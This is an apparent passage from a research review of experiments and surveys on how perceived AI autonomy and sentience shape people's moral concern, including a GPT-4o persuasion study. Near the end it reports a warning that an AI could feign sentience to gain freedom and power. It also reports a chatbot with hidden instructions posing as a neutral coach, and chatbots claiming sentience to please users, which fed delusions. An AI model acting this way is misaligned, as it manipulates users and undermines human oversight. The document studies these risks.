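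The researchers' measure of mind may have increased the difference. Their scale included "having feelings" as well as thinking, and the sentience description had just told participants that Corion had feelings. Ratings of Corion's mind and sentience correlated so strongly (0.84 to 0.89) that the two scales measured nearly the same thing.

Sentience had much less of an advantage over autonomy on the questions about how people should treat AI. Sentience had the larger effect on good treatment in the third experiment, but autonomy had the larger effect when the first two experiments are compared (0.44 versus 0.24). The two effects were similar in the fourth. The evidence that sentience matters more is therefore much stronger for whether people see a mind in AI than for whether they think AI deserves moral concern.

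In the fourth experiment, participants showed the least moral concern for Corion when it had neither capacity. Their concern was not reliably higher when it had both than when it had only one, so a system that already seems independent may gain little extra concern by also seeming to have feelings. But participants read descriptions that presented Corion's feelings as fact, whereas people who hear a chatbot claim to have feelings must first decide whether to believe it.

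### When independence looks like a threat

Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small, at 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the fourth. Sentience had this effect in only one of the three experiments that varied it. Pauketat and colleagues describe an earlier study in which calling a robot autonomous made people feel more threatened and more supportive of halting robotics research. In their own experiments, autonomy did not increase support for bans.

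In the survey by Lima and colleagues, people were also slightly more willing to grant rights to machines described as "fully autonomous". Autonomy can apparently make a machine seem both more deserving of rights and more dangerous. A machine that asked for more freedom might therefore lose support among people who focus on the danger, but participants did not decide on such a request in either study.

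In *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people about the AI applications they already used. People who saw these applications as more autonomous felt a greater threat to their freedom and more irritation at it (reactance). But these people also found the applications better tailored to them, which cancelled out the harm that reactance did to their attitudes. The link between autonomy and a sense of threat was stronger among people who felt more in control themselves.

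These are correlations, so some people may have called an application autonomous because it already annoyed them. If the pattern is causal, though, it helps explain why developers give coding agents so much freedom while survey respondents reject autonomy for AI. An agent that acts alone finishes the user's work, whereas the owner of an assistant that abandons its calculations to read about the wind loses control and gets nothing in return. By this reasoning, an AI system should be more likely to get independence if it asks for it in order to serve the user than if it says it is owed it.

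### Answers to an unfamiliar question

Many people who answer these surveys know little about AI. In the nationally representative AIMS sample of late 2024, 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences the survey listed. When asked whether sentient AI already existed, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. Caviola points out that attitudes may be easy to change because people may not have thought deeply about the subject. That would explain why the answers Lima and colleagues collected changed when the question used a different verb or people spent a minute reading.

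It is also unclear what the 17% meant. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes a genuine belief that a chatbot is conscious from a merely verbal endorsement. A person might tick "yes" because a chatbot seems lifelike, without believing that closing the chat window could hurt it. Asking respondents what they would do differently if the answer were "no" might help tell the two apart.

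Respondents give up nothing by supporting a right, so their answers may overstate what they would grant. They have also usually never met the machine, which could make them understate it. Lima's participants mostly opposed paying robots, whereas the children who had met Robovie were more evenly divided, but age could explain this difference as easily as the meeting. Caviola notes that a belief in AI sentience might also affect only some decisions, such as how people deal with chatbots but not how they vote.

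Results also depend on where researchers find their participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS survey to another 1,510 people from Prolific, the platform that supplied participants for the Corion experiments. In this group, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the nationally representative sample, and the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. People on Prolific had more experience with AI but expressed less moral concern for it and saw it as less risky. Demographic differences explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so adjusting for age, politics or experience with AI would leave most of it.

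This problem is more serious for percentages than for experiments. Random assignment still shows that the description of Corion changed opinions among Prolific participants, although the change might be larger or smaller among people who have never used a chatbot.

### When an AI argues for digital minds

In 2024, Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola, who designed the AI Harm Game, tested whether a language model could increase people's concern for digital beings. They recruited 400 US adults through Prolific and analysed the answers of 397. Participants read about "digital humans", exact computer simulations of people's bodies and brains, and rated how bad it would be to harm one, from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human). They rated harm to chimpanzees on the same scale.

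GPT-4o then argued with each participant over four rounds. It argued to a randomly chosen group that harming a digital human is as wrong as harming a biological one, and made the same case for chimpanzees to the others. Afterwards participants saw their earlier ratings and could change them.

| Being discussed | Badness of harm, before | Badness of harm, after | Capacity to suffer, before | Capacity to suffer, after |
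|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans | 44.4 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Chimpanzees | 83.9 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Concern for digital humans rose by 12.5 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the change among people who had discussed chimpanzees. Ratings for chimpanzees had less room to rise, so their smaller change does not show that people are more open-minded about machines than about animals.

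Participants were told that digital humans could suffer exactly as much as biological ones, yet they initially rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at only about half the human level. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a simulation can feel at all. Among participants who considered a being equally intelligent, those who rated its capacity to suffer 10 points higher rated harming it about 6.5 points worse. Ratings of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose by 10 points, so this change could account for roughly half the increase in concern. This estimate is rough because it relies on a correlation.

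Some participants may also have changed their answers out of politeness. They had just heard four rounds of argument for one view when the survey showed them their earlier answers and invited revisions. Allen and Caviola accept that such pressure probably explains part of the effect. They measured opinions only at the end of the session, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasted. They planned to contact participants again about a month later. In another experiment, conversations with a language model increased support for transgender rights, but the effect had weakened a week later.

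GPT-4o argued on behalf of simulated humans that do not exist, not itself, so participants could agree without owing GPT-4o any better treatment. An AI that argued for its own rights would have an obvious interest in the answer. Caviola warns elsewhere that an AI whose goals conflict with human interests could persuade people that it is sentient in order to gain freedom and power. People who know of this risk might discount everything such an AI said, while others might find a first-person appeal more moving than an argument about strangers. Researchers could test this by giving four groups the same arguments, attributed to an AI speaking for itself, an AI speaking for other AIs, a human advocate, or nobody in particular.

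Newer experiments have studied moral persuasion by chatbots, but not on AI rights. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that outlasted the conversation. Its chatbot introduced itself as a neutral ethics coach but had hidden instructions to raise low ratings of an immoral act and lower high ones. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether such influence can last for weeks. It also reviews evidence that people distrust advice from algorithms partly because they think algorithms have no human mind. This distrust would particularly hinder an AI trying to convince people that it has one.

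Outside experiments, some users have come to believe that their chatbots are sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations in which users had developed delusional beliefs. All the users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one case the chatbot had claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient, for example by writing, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages, which suggests that a chatbot can start claiming sentience in response to what the user seems to want. The researchers chose these users because of their delusions, so the logs cannot show how often such claims persuade people.
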